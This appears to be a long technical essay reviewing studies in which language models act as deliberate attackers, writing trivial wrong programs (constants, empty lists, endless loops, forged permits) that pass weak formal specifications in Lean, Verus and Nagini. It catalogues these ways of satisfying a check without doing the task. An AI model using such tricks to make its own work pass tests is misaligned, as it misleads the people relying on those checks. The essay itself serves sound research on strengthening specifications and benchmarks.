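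Next, they need specifications to attack. Six mostly older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write these from the task descriptions. GPT-5.3-Codex then acts as the attacker. Its prompt gives it the role of a "lazy" code hacker and asks for five different programs that satisfy the postcondition without solving the task. The prompt warns that a program that solves the task perfectly counts as a failure. It also suggests some approaches:

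- return a constant, such as 0 or the empty list
- return the input unchanged
- make up a list of the right length
- delete everything, if the postcondition only forbids certain elements

A long list of rules forbids the attacker from cheating in Lean itself, such as by leaving a proof unfinished, adding an axiom, writing a function that never ends, or redefining what "equal" means.

VeriScale runs each of these programs on the valid inputs and filters the results. Let M be the reference implementation, M′ the attacker's program and Q the postcondition under attack. For a valid input x, VeriScale keeps the output M′(x) if

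M′(x) ≠ M(x) and Q(x, M′(x)) is true

The kept outputs then serve as tests for other specifications of the same task, which should reject them. Unlike AlphaVerus, VeriScale compares each output with a right answer. It evaluates the postcondition only on the inputs it has, without requiring a proof that the program satisfies it on every input. A program may therefore pass on one input and fail on another, but a single accepted wrong output is enough to show that the specification is too weak. Not requiring a proof avoids a serious obstacle, because proofs in Lean were hard for models when VERINA appeared. The best model that Ye and colleagues tested proved only 3.6 per cent of the tasks in one attempt.

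If the attacker finds no program that works, VeriScale takes VERINA's reference specification, removes some of its clauses and attacks what is left. The resulting outputs are still wrong, so they are useful as tests. But because VeriScale itself created the weakness that the attacker exploited in these cases, the number of outputs it collected doesn't measure how often language models write weak specifications.

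### Seven false insertion sorts

One VERINA task is to write an insertion sort for lists of integers. Bai and colleagues show seven trivial programs for this task and run them on the input [0, −1, −2, −3, −4], for which the right output is [−4, −3, −2, −1, 0]. The last column of this table adds, for each program, a loose specification that it satisfies on every input.

| What the program returns | Output for the test input | A specification it satisfies |
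|---|---|---|
| The input in reverse | [−4, −3, −2, −1, 0] | permutation |
| The first element, repeated | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | ascending, same length, every value from the input |
| Zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0, 0] | ascending, same length |
| 0, 1, 2 and so on | [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] | ascending without repeats, same length |
| The empty list | [] | ascending |
| The input unchanged | [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] | permutation |
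| Only the first element | [0] | ascending, every value from the input |

Six of the seven outputs are wrong. Reversing the list gives the right answer only because the test input is in descending order. All seven programs would fail on the input [3, 1, 2], since its reverse is [2, 1, 3], which is not sorted.

Bai and colleagues use such counts to choose which inputs to keep in a smaller test suite. An input exposes a trivial program if the program gives a wrong output on it. They want a small set of inputs that exposes every trivial program the full set exposes. Finding the smallest such set is hard in general, so they approximate it by repeatedly picking the input that exposes the most programs not yet exposed. They then add other inputs that expose many programs, up to a limit of about 50 inputs per task.

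With [0, −1, −2, −3, −4] in the suite, the only program left to expose is the one that reverses its input. An input such as [−1, −2] would not expose it, because reversing that list also sorts it. Inputs chosen at random, or only because they look different from each other, could also fail to expose it.

### Larger test suites and lower scores

Bai and colleagues call the full set of new tests VerinaPlus and the smaller set VerinaLite. The table shows the average number of tests per task.

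| | VERINA | VerinaPlus | VerinaLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs with right outputs | 5.89 | 370.07 | 52.34 |
| Wrong outputs | 12.69 | 1,114.01 | 202.35 |
| Invalid inputs | 0.65 | 119.00 | 15.80 |

Calls to language models for the expansion cost $58.89, or about 31 cents per task. The cost was low because the models wrote relatively few programs, which ordinary computers then ran on many inputs. This also makes the wrong outputs repetitive. A task has about three wrong outputs for every valid input, and hundreds of them may come from a single program that returns an empty list.

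Eight newer models then wrote specifications and code for all 189 tasks. Every model scored lower on VerinaPlus than on VERINA. GPT-5.5, which did best on VERINA, fell from 130 good specifications (68.78 per cent) to 84 (44.44 per cent), and from 183 good programs (96.83 per cent) to 163 (86.24 per cent). VerinaLite gave similar scores to VerinaPlus but took less time to score the specifications, 1.38 times as long as VERINA rather than 1.80 times.

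VerinaPlus also produced fewer "unknown" results. Depending on how these are counted, Claude Opus 4.7's specifications scored between 64.55 and 77.78 per cent on VERINA, and between 45.50 and 50.26 per cent on VerinaPlus. Much of the decrease probably comes from unknown results becoming failures, because one definite failure is enough to fail a specification even if other tests remain unresolved.

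VERINA clearly let many faulty specifications through. It is harder to tell how many of the extra failures are due to the trivial programs, because VeriScale expanded all three kinds of test at once. VERINA had fewer than one invalid input per task, so it barely tested whether a precondition was too weak. Some of the 46 GPT-5.5 specifications that newly failed may have failed only on the added invalid inputs, which are unrelated to the attacker, and others may have rejected a correct output. Bai and colleagues show one specification that rejects all of VERINA's wrong outputs but accepts some of theirs. To measure the attacker's contribution, they would need to compare its outputs with an equal number of randomly altered ones.

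The code scores depend even less on the trivial programs. Each code test pairs a valid input with its correct output, and the new inputs in VerinaPlus came from the model's suggestions and the random variations. The attacker's programs only influenced which of these inputs went into VerinaLite. On VerinaPlus, 20 fewer of GPT-5.5's programs passed, which shows that six ordinary tests per task were too few.

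Bai and colleagues also conclude that writing specifications is fundamentally harder for models than writing code, because the specification scores fell by about 24 percentage points and the code scores by about 11. (They call these drops "relative", but in relative terms GPT-5.5 lost 35 per cent of its good specifications and 11 per cent of its good programs.) But the specification test is more demanding. Code only has to give the right output for each valid input, whereas a specification also has to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs, many of which VeriScale selected because another specification had wrongly accepted them.

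### What the lazy programmer needs

VeriScale requires a correct precondition and a reference implementation for each task. A benchmark provides these, but a developer specifying a new function usually has neither. Even with a reference, the filter treats every output that differs from the reference output as wrong, so a specification that rightly accepts both shortest routes on the road map could score lower.

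The results also depend on the attacker's skill. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that Lean's strict types may keep a model from writing the more sophisticated attacks. If no attack succeeds, the specification may be good, or Lean may have rejected the code for an attack that was otherwise sound. The prompt asks for all five programs in a single reply, so the attacker cannot correct one after seeing why it failed.

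The prompt steers the attacker towards crude programs. All seven false sorts are at most a few lines long, and none compares two elements. To exploit a sorting specification that is loose only for long lists, a program would have to contain most of a real sorting algorithm, which the prompt tells the attacker not to write. FAST is better suited to finding such faults because it starts from a correct program.

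## How verifier feedback affects the search for wrong programs

The attacker that Bai and colleagues used wrote all five programs in one reply, so it got no feedback from Lean on any of them. Agrawal (2026), in *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, tested the effect of such feedback in Verus. Language models given results from the compiler, the verifier and the tests found fewer than half as many witnesses as models that started afresh each time. This is surprising because programmers usually do better when they can read the error messages and try again.

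### Twelve specifications with a missing clause

Agrawal took 12 functions from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, each with an expert-reviewed Verus specification. Agrawal weakened each of the 12 specifications by removing or relaxing one postcondition. Five kept another meaningful condition on the output. The other seven kept only their preconditions, so nothing connected the output to the input.

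One of the five comes from a task that Mawhiba's *Beautiful Year* sets out: find the first year after a given one whose digits are all different. The given year lies between 1000 and 9000, and the answer for 1987 is 2013. Agrawal dropped the requirement that the answer be the smallest such year. In simplified form, the weakened specification and one of the wrong programs look like this:

```
fn beautiful_year(y: u32) -> (r: u32)
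    requires 1000 <= y <= 9000,
    ensures
        r > y,
        distinct_digits(r),
        // removed: no year between y and r has distinct digits
{
    9876
}
```

The number 9876 has four different digits and is later than every allowed year, so the program passes without reading its input. Another of the five tasks, described in Luogu's *CF492A Vanya and Cubes*, is to find the height of the tallest pyramid you can build from n cubes. If the specification omits "tallest", a program can pass by always returning 0.

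One of the seven fully open tasks comes from Luogu's *CF4A Watermelon*, which asks whether a watermelon of w kilos can be cut into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilos. One model answered "yes if w is at least 6", which is wrong for 4 kilos because they can be divided into 2 and 2. The program still passed because the specification no longer had any condition on the answer. A program that always said yes would have passed too.

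The prompt describes the task and shows the weakened specification. It also helps the attacker a good deal by stating that someone has deliberately weakened the specification and by listing eight known-wrong mutations that Agrawal wrote by hand. The attacker has to answer with a single Rust expression, without loops or statements.

Each attempt calls a model three times. Software ranks the three resulting programs, giving priority to those that parse, then to those that satisfy the weakened specification, then to those that compile, and finally to those that fail the most visible tests. Only the top program goes forward. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B) each made three attempts at each of the 12 tasks, for a total of 144 attempts for each way of running the search.

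### What counts as a certified witness

The chosen program has to pass four tests:

1. **It verifies against the weakened specification.** Otherwise it is only a wrong program, and the specification already excludes it.
2. **It no longer verifies once Agrawal restores the missing postcondition.** This ties the program to the clause that Agrawal removed.
3. **It compiles and runs.** A program that doesn't run has no behaviour to judge.
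4. **It gives a wrong answer on at least one of the task's official tests.** Without this, a correct program could count as a witness whenever Verus failed to find the proof for the full specification.

The second and fourth tests overlap. If the full specification is correct, a program that fails an official test can't verify against it. If such a program did verify, that would point to a different gap, one in VeriContest's full specification. Such gaps are possible. While building the benchmark, Xie and colleagues found and repaired at least 73 postconditions that were too weak. A developer with an unfinished specification couldn't run the second test, because it needs the missing clause.

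Some official tests also help choose the best of the three programs, so Agrawal held back two tests per task as a separate check. Of the 85 witnesses that models found without feedback, 79 also failed at least one of the held-back tests.

### Four ways to run the search

Agrawal compared four policies. All begin with the same prompt and allow three calls, but they differ in what the second and third calls contain.

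| Policy | What the later calls contain | Certified witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh calls | The original prompt again, and nothing from earlier calls | 85 of 144 (59.0%) |
| Blank feedback | The previous program, with every result given as "not evaluated" | 71 of 144 (49.3%) |
| Real feedback | The previous program, with compiler, verifier and test results | 39 of 144 (27.1%) |
| Self-assessment | The previous program, with a request to judge it before revising it | 34 of 144 (23.6%) |

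Fresh calls did better than real feedback on 11 of the 12 tasks. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about six times in a thousand. The average difference per task was 31.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 21.5 to 38.9. All four models did better with fresh calls, by 30.6 to 36.1 points.

Agrawal repeated the fresh calls 48 hours later with identical prompts and again got 85 witnesses. The two runs agreed on success or failure in 122 of the 144 cases. Both succeeded in 74 cases, and the two programs were identical in only 31 of them. The total is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

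The blank-feedback policy is the most informative part of the design. Real feedback differs from fresh calls in two ways, because the model sees its previous program and also learns how that program did. Blank feedback keeps the previous program and the wording of the prompt but removes the results. It therefore splits the gap into two parts:

59.0 − 27.1 = (59.0 − 49.3) + (49.3 − 27.1)

31.9 = 9.7 + 22.2

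About 70 per cent of the gap comes from the content of the feedback, and the rest from the other differences between revising a program and starting again.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, let small code models retry failed exercises in ordinary programming up to eight times. The smallest model eventually solved 74.9 per cent of the tasks when each retry started from the original prompt, but only 68.8 per cent when it also saw its failed program and a notice saying only that it was wrong. Models that saw their failed program wrote nearly the same one again in 33 to 68 per cent of retries, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when they didn't see it.

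The 9.7 points may not all be due to this kind of anchoring, because fresh calls had more help as well as a clean start. In the prompts that Agrawal prints, every fresh call includes the eight known-wrong mutations and a list of formatting rules, while later calls in the feedback policies include neither. This difference doesn't affect the 22.2 points, since the blank and real feedback policies use the same prompt for later calls, apart from the results.

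Real feedback does not have this effect in every kind of task. In Verma's experiment, real test results made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repair with error messages matched or beat fresh samples for three of four models writing ordinary programs. The contrast is sharper when the goal is a correct proof. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a program and its specification and asked for the Verus proof. It succeeded on 20.5 per cent of the problems with ten independent tries and on 48.5 per cent with ten rounds of repair based on Verus's error messages.

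### Does feedback steer the attacker towards the right answer?

Agrawal's explanation is that feedback has the opposite role in this search. Suppose the attacker has written the pyramid program that always returns 0. Verus accepts it and the tests fail, which is what the attacker needs. But a list of failed tests looks like a request to fix a bug, and a model that fixes the bug produces a correct program, which can't serve as a witness. The prompt tries to prevent this by repeating that the goal is a program that the task rejects, and by suggesting that the model consider preserving the failure if a program verifies but fails tests.

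The explanation fits the difference between blank and real feedback, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Agrawal doesn't report how many of the later programs were correct answers, and the policy supplies the compiler, verifier and test results together, so we can't tell which of them made the search less successful. The low score for self-assessment is only weak evidence for the explanation. Asking a model whether its program is right could also prompt it to correct the program, but that policy changes the task in other ways by asking for a written assessment along with the program.

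The first fresh call produced a witness in 38 of the 144 attempts (26.4 per cent), and the loop of three calls with real feedback produced one in 39. The loop's first call uses the same prompt as the fresh call, so it probably found about 38 witnesses too. If so, the two calls with feedback added almost none. By comparison, two more fresh calls added 47, and two calls with blank feedback added about 33.

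A later correction can't erase a witness from the first call, because the software keeps all three programs and picks the best. The feedback must therefore do most of its harm in attempts whose first program was not a witness. Verus may, for example, have rejected that program, and the model may then have turned it into a correct one or another failure. But feedback did not always move models towards a correct program, since in 28 of the loop's 39 successful attempts the selected program came from the third call, after the model had seen feedback twice.

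The success of fresh calls needs no special explanation. If each call finds a witness with probability 0.264, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.264)³ ≈ 0.60

which is close to the observed 59.0 per cent. (Some tasks are easier than others, so this is only a rough check.)

Broken syntax accounts for a small part of the gap. At least one program failed to parse in 49 of the 144 attempts with real feedback, but in only 15 of the attempts with fresh calls. Agrawal wrote a tool that closes open brackets, deletes stray semicolons and extracts the expression from surrounding text, then repeated the certification. The totals rose to 52 witnesses for real feedback and 91 for fresh calls, which still leaves a gap of 27.1 percentage points. The later prompts also lacked the earlier instruction to reply with only the expression. Restoring it raised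 the total for real feedback from 39 to 41.

### What a witness is worth in repair

Agrawal added four more VeriContest tasks, for a total of 16, to test whether witnesses help fix a specification. For each task, a model received the description, the weakened specification, a witness, and a test that the witness failed. It had to strengthen the specification enough to exclude the witness and similar mistakes without excluding correct programs. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote three programs from each version of each specification, and Agrawal counted how many were correct under the full specification.

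| Specification that Claude Sonnet 5 received | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 of 48 (29.2%) |
| Repaired with the best program from the real-feedback loop | 30 of 48 (62.5%) |
| Repaired with a witness from the first run of fresh calls | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Repaired with a witness from the second run of fresh calls | 39 of 48 (81.3%) |
| Intended | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |

Of the 48 programs, 42 verified against the weakened specifications, but only 14 still did after Agrawal restored the missing clause. Repair closed most of the gap to the intended specifications. The two runs of fresh calls differ by only two programs, so there is no reason to prefer either.

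The figure in the first row is surprisingly low. Claude Sonnet 5 also had the task description and the visible tests, so it could have ignored the loose specification and solved the problem from those. Xie and colleagues report that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote correct code for 93.8 per cent of all VeriContest problems from the description alone. The requirement to write a single expression can't be the main obstacle, because it also applied to the 44 successes with the intended specifications. Perhaps the model treated the specification as the real task and the description as background. If so, a loose specification can do harm even when the model also has a better description of the task. But Agrawal doesn't investigate this, and a different prompt might change the result considerably.

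The table also doesn't show how much the witnesses contributed. A language model that reads "find the tallest pyramid" next to a specification that doesn't require maximal height might well add the missing clause without seeing a wrong program. To measure the witnesses' contribution, Agrawal would have needed a condition in which the model strengthened the specification without a witness.

The comparison between the two sources of witnesses has a similar problem. For three tasks, the real-feedback loop found at most one certified witness. The repair then used the loop's highest-ranked program even if it wasn't a witness, and the prompt still called it one. The 62.5 per cent therefore measures the whole workflow, including its failures to find witnesses. Repairs based on the second run of fresh calls did better on nine tasks, by one program out of three each time, and equally well on the other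 seven.

The experiment also measures only one round of repair, and a specification repaired once may still accept wrong programs. In the pyramid task, for example, requiring the result to be at least 1 rules out the program that always returns 0 but still accepts one that always returns 1.

### How far the result reaches

The success rates are hard to interpret because seven of the 12 tasks are fully open, meaning that any constant of the right type satisfies their specifications. The constants 0 and 9876 satisfy two of the others. A script that returned one suitable constant for each task should find witnesses for at least nine tasks, or 75 per cent, and outperform every policy in the experiment. Fresh calls succeeded on 59.5 per cent of the attempts at fully open tasks and on 58.3 per cent of the rest. If the main difficulty were spotting a loophole, the fully open tasks should have been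 much easier. Agrawal acknowledges that these tasks partly measure whether a model can produce a valid expression that passes all the checks.

This weakness affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between policies. On the five tasks that kept a meaningful condition, real feedback produced witnesses in 20.0 per cent of attempts, a gap of 38.3 points, compared with a gap of 27.4 points on the fully open tasks. So the harm from feedback is not limited to tasks where any constant satisfies the specification.

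These results come from 12 short functions and one researcher's software. Repeated attempts at the same function can't replace a wider range of functions, so Agrawal uses the task, rather than the attempt, as the statistical unit. A preliminary extension to eight more tasks gave a similar result: fresh calls produced 49 witnesses out of 96, and real feedback produced 21.

Stronger models may behave differently. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved every program in VeriContest correct through Lean. Agrawal's main comparison includes no model that strong. In Verma's experiments, seeing a failed program did less harm to more capable models. Agrawal's four models don't show this trend. Claude Sonnet 5 found the most witnesses but also had the largest gap between fresh calls and real feedback.

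The effect did not appear in Dafny or Lean. In Dafny, the stronger models found nearly everything under any policy, which left little room for a difference. Qwen did slightly better with real feedback (23 of 24) than with fresh calls (21 of 24). In Lean, on 24 tasks from VERINA, the search succeeded in 14 of 48 cases with real feedback and in 12 with fresh calls. A second run of fresh calls succeeded in only 8, so chance could explain a difference of two. These results don't show that feedback helps in either language, but they also don't support a general rule that an attacker should never see the verifier's output. Agrawal suggests that Rust's strict rules on types, ownership and arithmetic give feedback more errors to correct, but hasn't tested this.

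Every specification in the main comparison had a gap, and the prompt said so, but a developer testing a specification doesn't know whether it has one. If the specification is sound, no wrong program can verify, so the verifier will reject every attack. For this reason, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses the verifier's result, not the attacker's report, to decide whether attacks on specifications for real repositories succeed. False alarms are more likely when a specification allows harmless variation, as with the two shortest routes on the road map, because an attacker told to expect a gap may report one of them as a mistake. Agrawal's experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen.

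## Twenty attacks on the specification of one Django repair

In *SWE-Proof*, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, attackers face specifications that were meant to have no gaps, whereas Agrawal's attackers knew that every specification they received had one. The collection covers 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' repair and tests that the repair must pass. For every issue, language model agents write formal specifications of the repaired behaviour for Nagini and for two systems based on Lean. Ma and colleagues accept a specification only if a correct program verifies, the original buggy program doesn't, and other agents have tried and failed to break it.

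One of the 500 repairs adds a single line to Django, a framework for building websites. Its Nagini specification has a full record of twenty attacks, one of which passed verification.

### What the attacker knows

The agent that writes a specification sees the issue, the code, the developers' repair and the tests. The attackers run separately from that agent and don't see the repair. Ma and colleagues reason that an agent that has already interpreted the issue is a poor judge of whether its own specification is faithful to the issue.

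Four attackers examine each specification. The first has the specification, the code and the verifier, and writes programs that might verify but that a reader of the issue would call wrong. The second looks for situations in which the specification and the issue disagree. The third tries to reconstruct the repair from the specification, because the benchmark also gives specifications to models as an aid, and a specification shouldn't reveal the answer. The fourth compares the verified program with the real repair, because Nagini verifies only a short Python model of the function that the repair changes, not Django itself.

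When an attacker reports that a specification is weak, software runs the attacker's program through the verifier, and the verifier's result decides whether the report counts. If the verifier accepts a wrong program, the specification goes back for revision, and the program is added to a set of test cases that later versions must reject. Ma and colleagues also keep the failed attacks, with the reason each one failed, so anyone can repeat them after a change.

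This arrangement protects against an attacker that exaggerates, but not against one that gives up too early. The attackers can also read the verifier's output while they work, and doing so reduced the number of witnesses in Agrawal's Verus experiment. Attackers that started from scratch each time might have found more witnesses.

### The missing line

Django represents each database record as a Python object. A saved object has an identifier, its primary key, that links it to a row in the database. When a program deletes the object, the row disappears but the Python object stays in memory, so Django should set the object's identifier to `None`. According to a comment on a later Django ticket, *Behavior of Model.delete() with regards to primary_key fields is not documented* (2023), having an identifier is the standard test of whether an object exists in the database. An object that keeps its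 old identifier therefore still looks saved.

The original bug report, Artur's *delete() on instances of models without any dependencies doesn't clear PKs*, says that Django skipped this step for objects that nothing else depends on. Django has a shortcut for them: it sends the database one deletion and returns immediately, before it reaches the code that clears identifiers. The developers traced the bug to an earlier change and marked it as a release blocker. The patch attached to Django's ticket adds a comment and one assignment. In simplified form, the repaired function looks like this:

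```
def delete_one(obj, db):
    count = db.remove_row(obj.pk)
    obj.pk = None                  # the repair
    return count
```

A specification that only required the identifier to be `None` at the end would miss most of what this function does. The function must also delete the right row and return the number of deleted rows that the database reported. If the deletion fails, the object must keep its identifier, because the row still exists. The function may send only one query, because the shortcut exists to save work and one of Django's existing tests checks the number of queries.

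### Permissions, a permit and receipts

The Nagini specification covers all of these requirements. The version below uses simpler names and leaves out two minor conditions, on the range of identifiers and the sign of the result:

```
def delete_one(obj, db):
    Requires(MustTerminate(2))
    Requires(Acc(obj.pk))
    Requires(obj.pk is not None)
    Requires(Permit())
    Ensures(Acc(obj.pk))
    Ensures(obj.pk is None)
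    Ensures(Deleted(db, Old(obj.pk), Result()))
    Exsures(Refusal, Acc(obj.pk))
    Exsures(Refusal, obj.pk is Old(obj.pk))
    Exsures(Refusal, NotDeleted(db, Old(obj.pk)))
```

`Requires` introduces a precondition and `Ensures` a postcondition. `Exsures` introduces a postcondition for when the function raises an exception, which here means the database refused the deletion. `Old(obj.pk)` is the object's identifier at the start, and `Result()` is the number the function returns.

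**Permissions.** In Nagini, a function needs a permission, written `Acc`, to read or change a field of an object. The caller lends `delete_one` the permission for `obj.pk` and gets it back when the function finishes. The specification grants no permission for any field of the database object, so the function can't read the totals stored there.

`Permit()` allows the function to send one deletion. Each call to `remove_row` uses up a permit, so a program that calls it twice has no permit left for the second call. The permit exists only in the proof, not when the program runs.

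**Receipts.** The receipts `Deleted` and `NotDeleted` also exist only in the proof, and only `remove_row` can issue them. To return normally, `delete_one` needs a `Deleted` receipt containing the caller's database, the object's original identifier and the number it returns. To report a refusal, it needs a `NotDeleted` receipt for the same database and identifier.

**Termination.** Without `MustTerminate`, Nagini checks only partial correctness. According to Nagini's documentation, a function specified to finish within n steps can call only functions with a bound lower than n, and all its loops must be specified to finish too. Here `delete_one` has a bound of 2 and `remove_row` has a bound of 1.

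The repair doesn't change `remove_row`, so Ma and colleagues assume its specification instead of proving it. They deliberately don't specify when the database rejects a deletion. If they specified, for example, that it always rejects negative identifiers, a program could treat those identifiers differently without accessing the database.

This assumption could be false, so they tested it on 93 calls to Django's real deletion code, including calls for rows that didn't exist and for identifiers at the limits of the allowed range. They also compared their model of the repaired function with the real one on 100,000 generated inputs and found no differences. The database refused the deletion in about a third of these runs, so the comparison covered both ways the function can end.

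### How the attacks failed

Mutation would have been little use against this specification because the correct program has no arithmetic or comparison to alter. Ma and colleagues therefore recorded their mutation check as not applicable. The attacker instead wrote twenty candidate programs, numbered 1 to 20.

The simplest candidates do too little. Candidate 1 is the original bug, which deletes the row but leaves the identifier in place. Candidate 6 clears the identifier unless it is 0, an error tests could easily miss because databases usually number rows from 1. The postcondition `obj.pk is None` rules out both programs.

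Candidate 7 is more dangerous. It works properly unless the identifier is the largest one allowed, in which case it deletes the row just before the right one and still clears the object's identifier. Its receipt is then for the wrong row, so it can't satisfy the postcondition. Candidate 5 creates a new database and deletes the row there, so its receipt is for the new database instead of the caller's.

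Other candidates try to send a second deletion. Candidate 10 retries if the database refuses the first one, which might be sensible in another program but here breaks the limit of one query. The refused deletion has already used up the permit, so Nagini rejects the second call.

Candidate 11 never contacts the database but reports that the database refused the deletion. It fails because reporting a refusal requires a `NotDeleted` receipt, which the program can get only by asking the database and being refused. Leroy's compiler specification and the one for daisy-nfsd both allow needless errors like Candidate 11's. Candidate 12 deletes the row and then reports a refusal, but fails because it has the wrong kind of receipt. Candidate 19 deletes the row and then sometimes raises an unrelated exception. It fails because the specification allows only the refusal exception.

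Candidate 13 clears the identifier before it contacts the database and doesn't restore it after a refusal, so the object would look deleted although its row still exists. Nagini rejects the program because the postcondition for refusals requires the original identifier.

Two candidates try to avoid ever reaching a postcondition. Candidate 8 does all of the work correctly and then enters an endless loop, along these lines:

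```
    count = db.remove_row(obj.pk)
    obj.pk = None
    while True:
        pass
    return count
```

The promise in the first line of the specification applies to every loop in the function, so each loop must come with a number that gets smaller on every pass and never falls below zero. An endless loop has no such number. Ma and colleagues note that the promise has to cover the whole function. If it were attached only to individual loops, the attacker could leave it off an endless loop and the program would verify.

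Candidate 17 calls itself instead of looping, behind a condition that looks as if it could never be true. The call fails because the function has a declared limit of 2 steps and can call only functions with a lower limit, so it cannot call itself.

### Two programs that broke an earlier version

An earlier version of the specification let the function read the database object's fields, and two wrong programs verified against it. One read the total number of completed deletions before sending its own, and restored the identifier if the database refused. The other ignored the number that `remove_row` returned and looked up the result of the last deletion instead:

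```
    db.remove_row(obj.pk)
    obj.pk = None
    return db.last_removed
```

This program deletes the right row, clears the identifier and returns the right number, but it is wrong because a real program would need an extra query to find out what the last deletion did. The first program has the same fault. Many of the searches described earlier compare return values and final identifiers, which would not reveal it.

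A postcondition describes the state in which a function ends, and reading a number doesn't change that state. If Ma and colleagues had added a postcondition against each of the two reads, it would have had to target some other difference between these programs and the correct one. The next attacker could then look for a difference that the postcondition didn't mention.

They instead removed every permission to read the database object's fields. The receipts now contain the information a correct program legitimately has. Nagini rejects the program above at its last line, before checking what the program does with the number. Ma and colleagues ran four programs of this kind against the new version, and all four failed. In the final set of twenty, candidates 2, 3 and 4 each read a different total and fail for the same reason. Candidate 14 makes up a number instead of reading one, and fails because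 it has no receipt for that number.

This kind of repair blocks more than the programs that prompted it. In Agrawal's pyramid task, by contrast, a clause that excludes one constant can still allow another. Ma and colleagues warn that a specification gradually stops describing the task if its writers keep adding preconditions until a particular attack stops working.

Removing a permission works only if no correct program needs it. Django's shortcut never has to query the database about earlier deletions, so it doesn't need that permission. For a function that sometimes had to check a total, the same change would make the specification too strong. Removing the permission also made this specification harder to read, because a reviewer has to understand permits and receipts to check a repair that anyone who knows Python can follow.

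### Checking the verdicts against Django's tests

One of the twenty candidates did verify. Candidate 16 clears the identifier first, then contacts the database, and puts the identifier back if the database refuses:

```
    old = obj.pk
    obj.pk = None
    try:
        return db.remove_row(old)
    except Refusal:
        obj.pk = old
        raise
```

To find out whether this is a flaw in the specification or another correct way to write the function, Ma and colleagues turned the candidate into a real change to Django and ran the tests for the issue. The change passed the test that the original code fails and the 40 tests that passed before the repair. They concluded that the specification correctly accepts the candidate.

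The program's behaviour supports this conclusion because it differs from that of the developers' repair only during the deletion. In a verified program, nothing else can read the identifier during that time, since `delete_one` holds the only permission for it.

Ma and colleagues also produced a structured English version of each specification, and the one for this issue might have rejected Candidate 16. It requires Django to clear the identifier after sending the deletion, so that a failed deletion doesn't leave a cleared identifier behind. Candidate 16 breaks this rule as worded, although it achieves the rule's purpose. The Nagini version constrains only the final state, so it allows either order.

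The tests can also show whether the verifier was right to reject a program. Candidate 2 returns the database's own total instead of the number from `remove_row`, and Nagini rejected it for reading a field without permission. Ma and colleagues made the equivalent change to Django, including the extra query it would need. In three separate runs, the change failed the existing test that allows only one query, so the rejection was justified.

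Together, the verifier and the tests can give four combinations of results:

| | The change passes the tests | The change fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| **The candidate verifies** | Probably a correct alternative (candidate 16) | The specification is too weak |
| **The verifier rejects it** | The specification may be too strong, or the verifier may have missed a proof | The rejection was justified (candidate 2) |

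The left-hand column is less certain because tests can miss faults. If Django had no test that counted queries, candidate 2 would probably have passed, and the specification would have looked too strong. When Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair all 500 issues, 85.0 per cent of its changes passed the tests, but a search for inputs on which they behaved wrongly reduced that figure to 58.2 per cent.

The right-hand column depends on how faithfully someone translates the candidate into a change to Django. Candidate 2 fails the test only because the translation includes a real query, which the Nagini model represents as a field read.

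### A proof that must fail and an attack without a verdict

These rejections would mean little if the specification were vacuous or its conditions made a normal return impossible. Ma and colleagues check for this by adding the claim "false" to the correct program just before it returns and confirming that the proof fails. DafnyCert uses the same check, and it has the same limitation here.

Candidate 15 tried to forge a permit. Some of Nagini's proof-only objects are names for a set of conditions, and a program can create one by showing that it meets those conditions. The permit has no conditions, so there is nothing to show. Nagini translates each program into a simpler language before it tries to prove anything, and candidate 15 never received a verdict because the translation step rejected it.

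Ma and colleagues count the attempt as neither a success nor a failure, because it is evidence about the tool rather than the specification. Of the 19 candidates with a verdict, Nagini rejected 18, and the other was correct. The forgery didn't work, but a later version of Nagini might translate the program, and someone would then have to run it again.

### Simpler specifications of the same repair

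The other formal specifications of this repair are shorter. The Velvet specification, written in a language for step-by-step programs inside Lean, treats the number of deleted rows as an input. It requires only that the function clear the identifier and return that number unchanged. Attackers tried nine programs against it and seven against the Lean version, and none succeeded.

These results cover less than the Nagini result. The Velvet specification has no database, so an attacker can't write a program that deletes the wrong row, tries again after a refusal or sends an extra query. A change to Django could do any of these, and only the tests or the attacker that compares the verified program with the real change could detect the fault.

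The Nagini version has a smaller gap of the same kind. Developers can give the primary key a different name in each kind of record, but in the model it is always `pk`. A change to Django that always cleared a field called `id` would fail for records whose primary key has another name, and Nagini could not detect the error.

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 had to repair the bug and write its own Nagini specification, with only the issue and the code to go on. Its repair was identical to the developers'. With the names changed, its specification was:

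```
def delete_one(obj):
    Requires(Acc(obj.pk))
    Ensures(Acc(obj.pk))
    Ensures(obj.pk is None)
    Ensures(Result() >= 0)
```

The original bug violates this specification, so it passes the most obvious check. But a program with the following body satisfies it without deleting anything:

```
    obj.pk = None
    return 0
```

An endless loop also satisfies the specification, which doesn't require the program to terminate. Three language model judges assessed whether the specification represented the issue and matched the repair, and all three accepted it with a stated confidence of 0.95. The only stated requirement in the issue is that Django should clear the identifier, and deletion of the row is assumed.

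## What attackers found and missed across 500 software issues

The twenty attacks on the Django deletion repair are part of a much larger record. Each of the 500 issues has four specifications, in Nagini, Velvet, plain Lean and structured English. Ma and colleagues produced the same four kinds for most of a second set of 266 issues from three other Python projects, where the average repair is about ten times as long. The attack results cover 3,002 specifications from the two sets combined.

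### Attacks on the finished specifications

For each specification, one attacker tried to write a wrong program that verifies. It failed on 2,997 specifications and succeeded on two. On two more, it could neither find an attack nor rule one out within its budget. These counts add up to 3,001, one short of the total of 3,002. Another attacker looked for disagreements between each specification and its issue, and found none.

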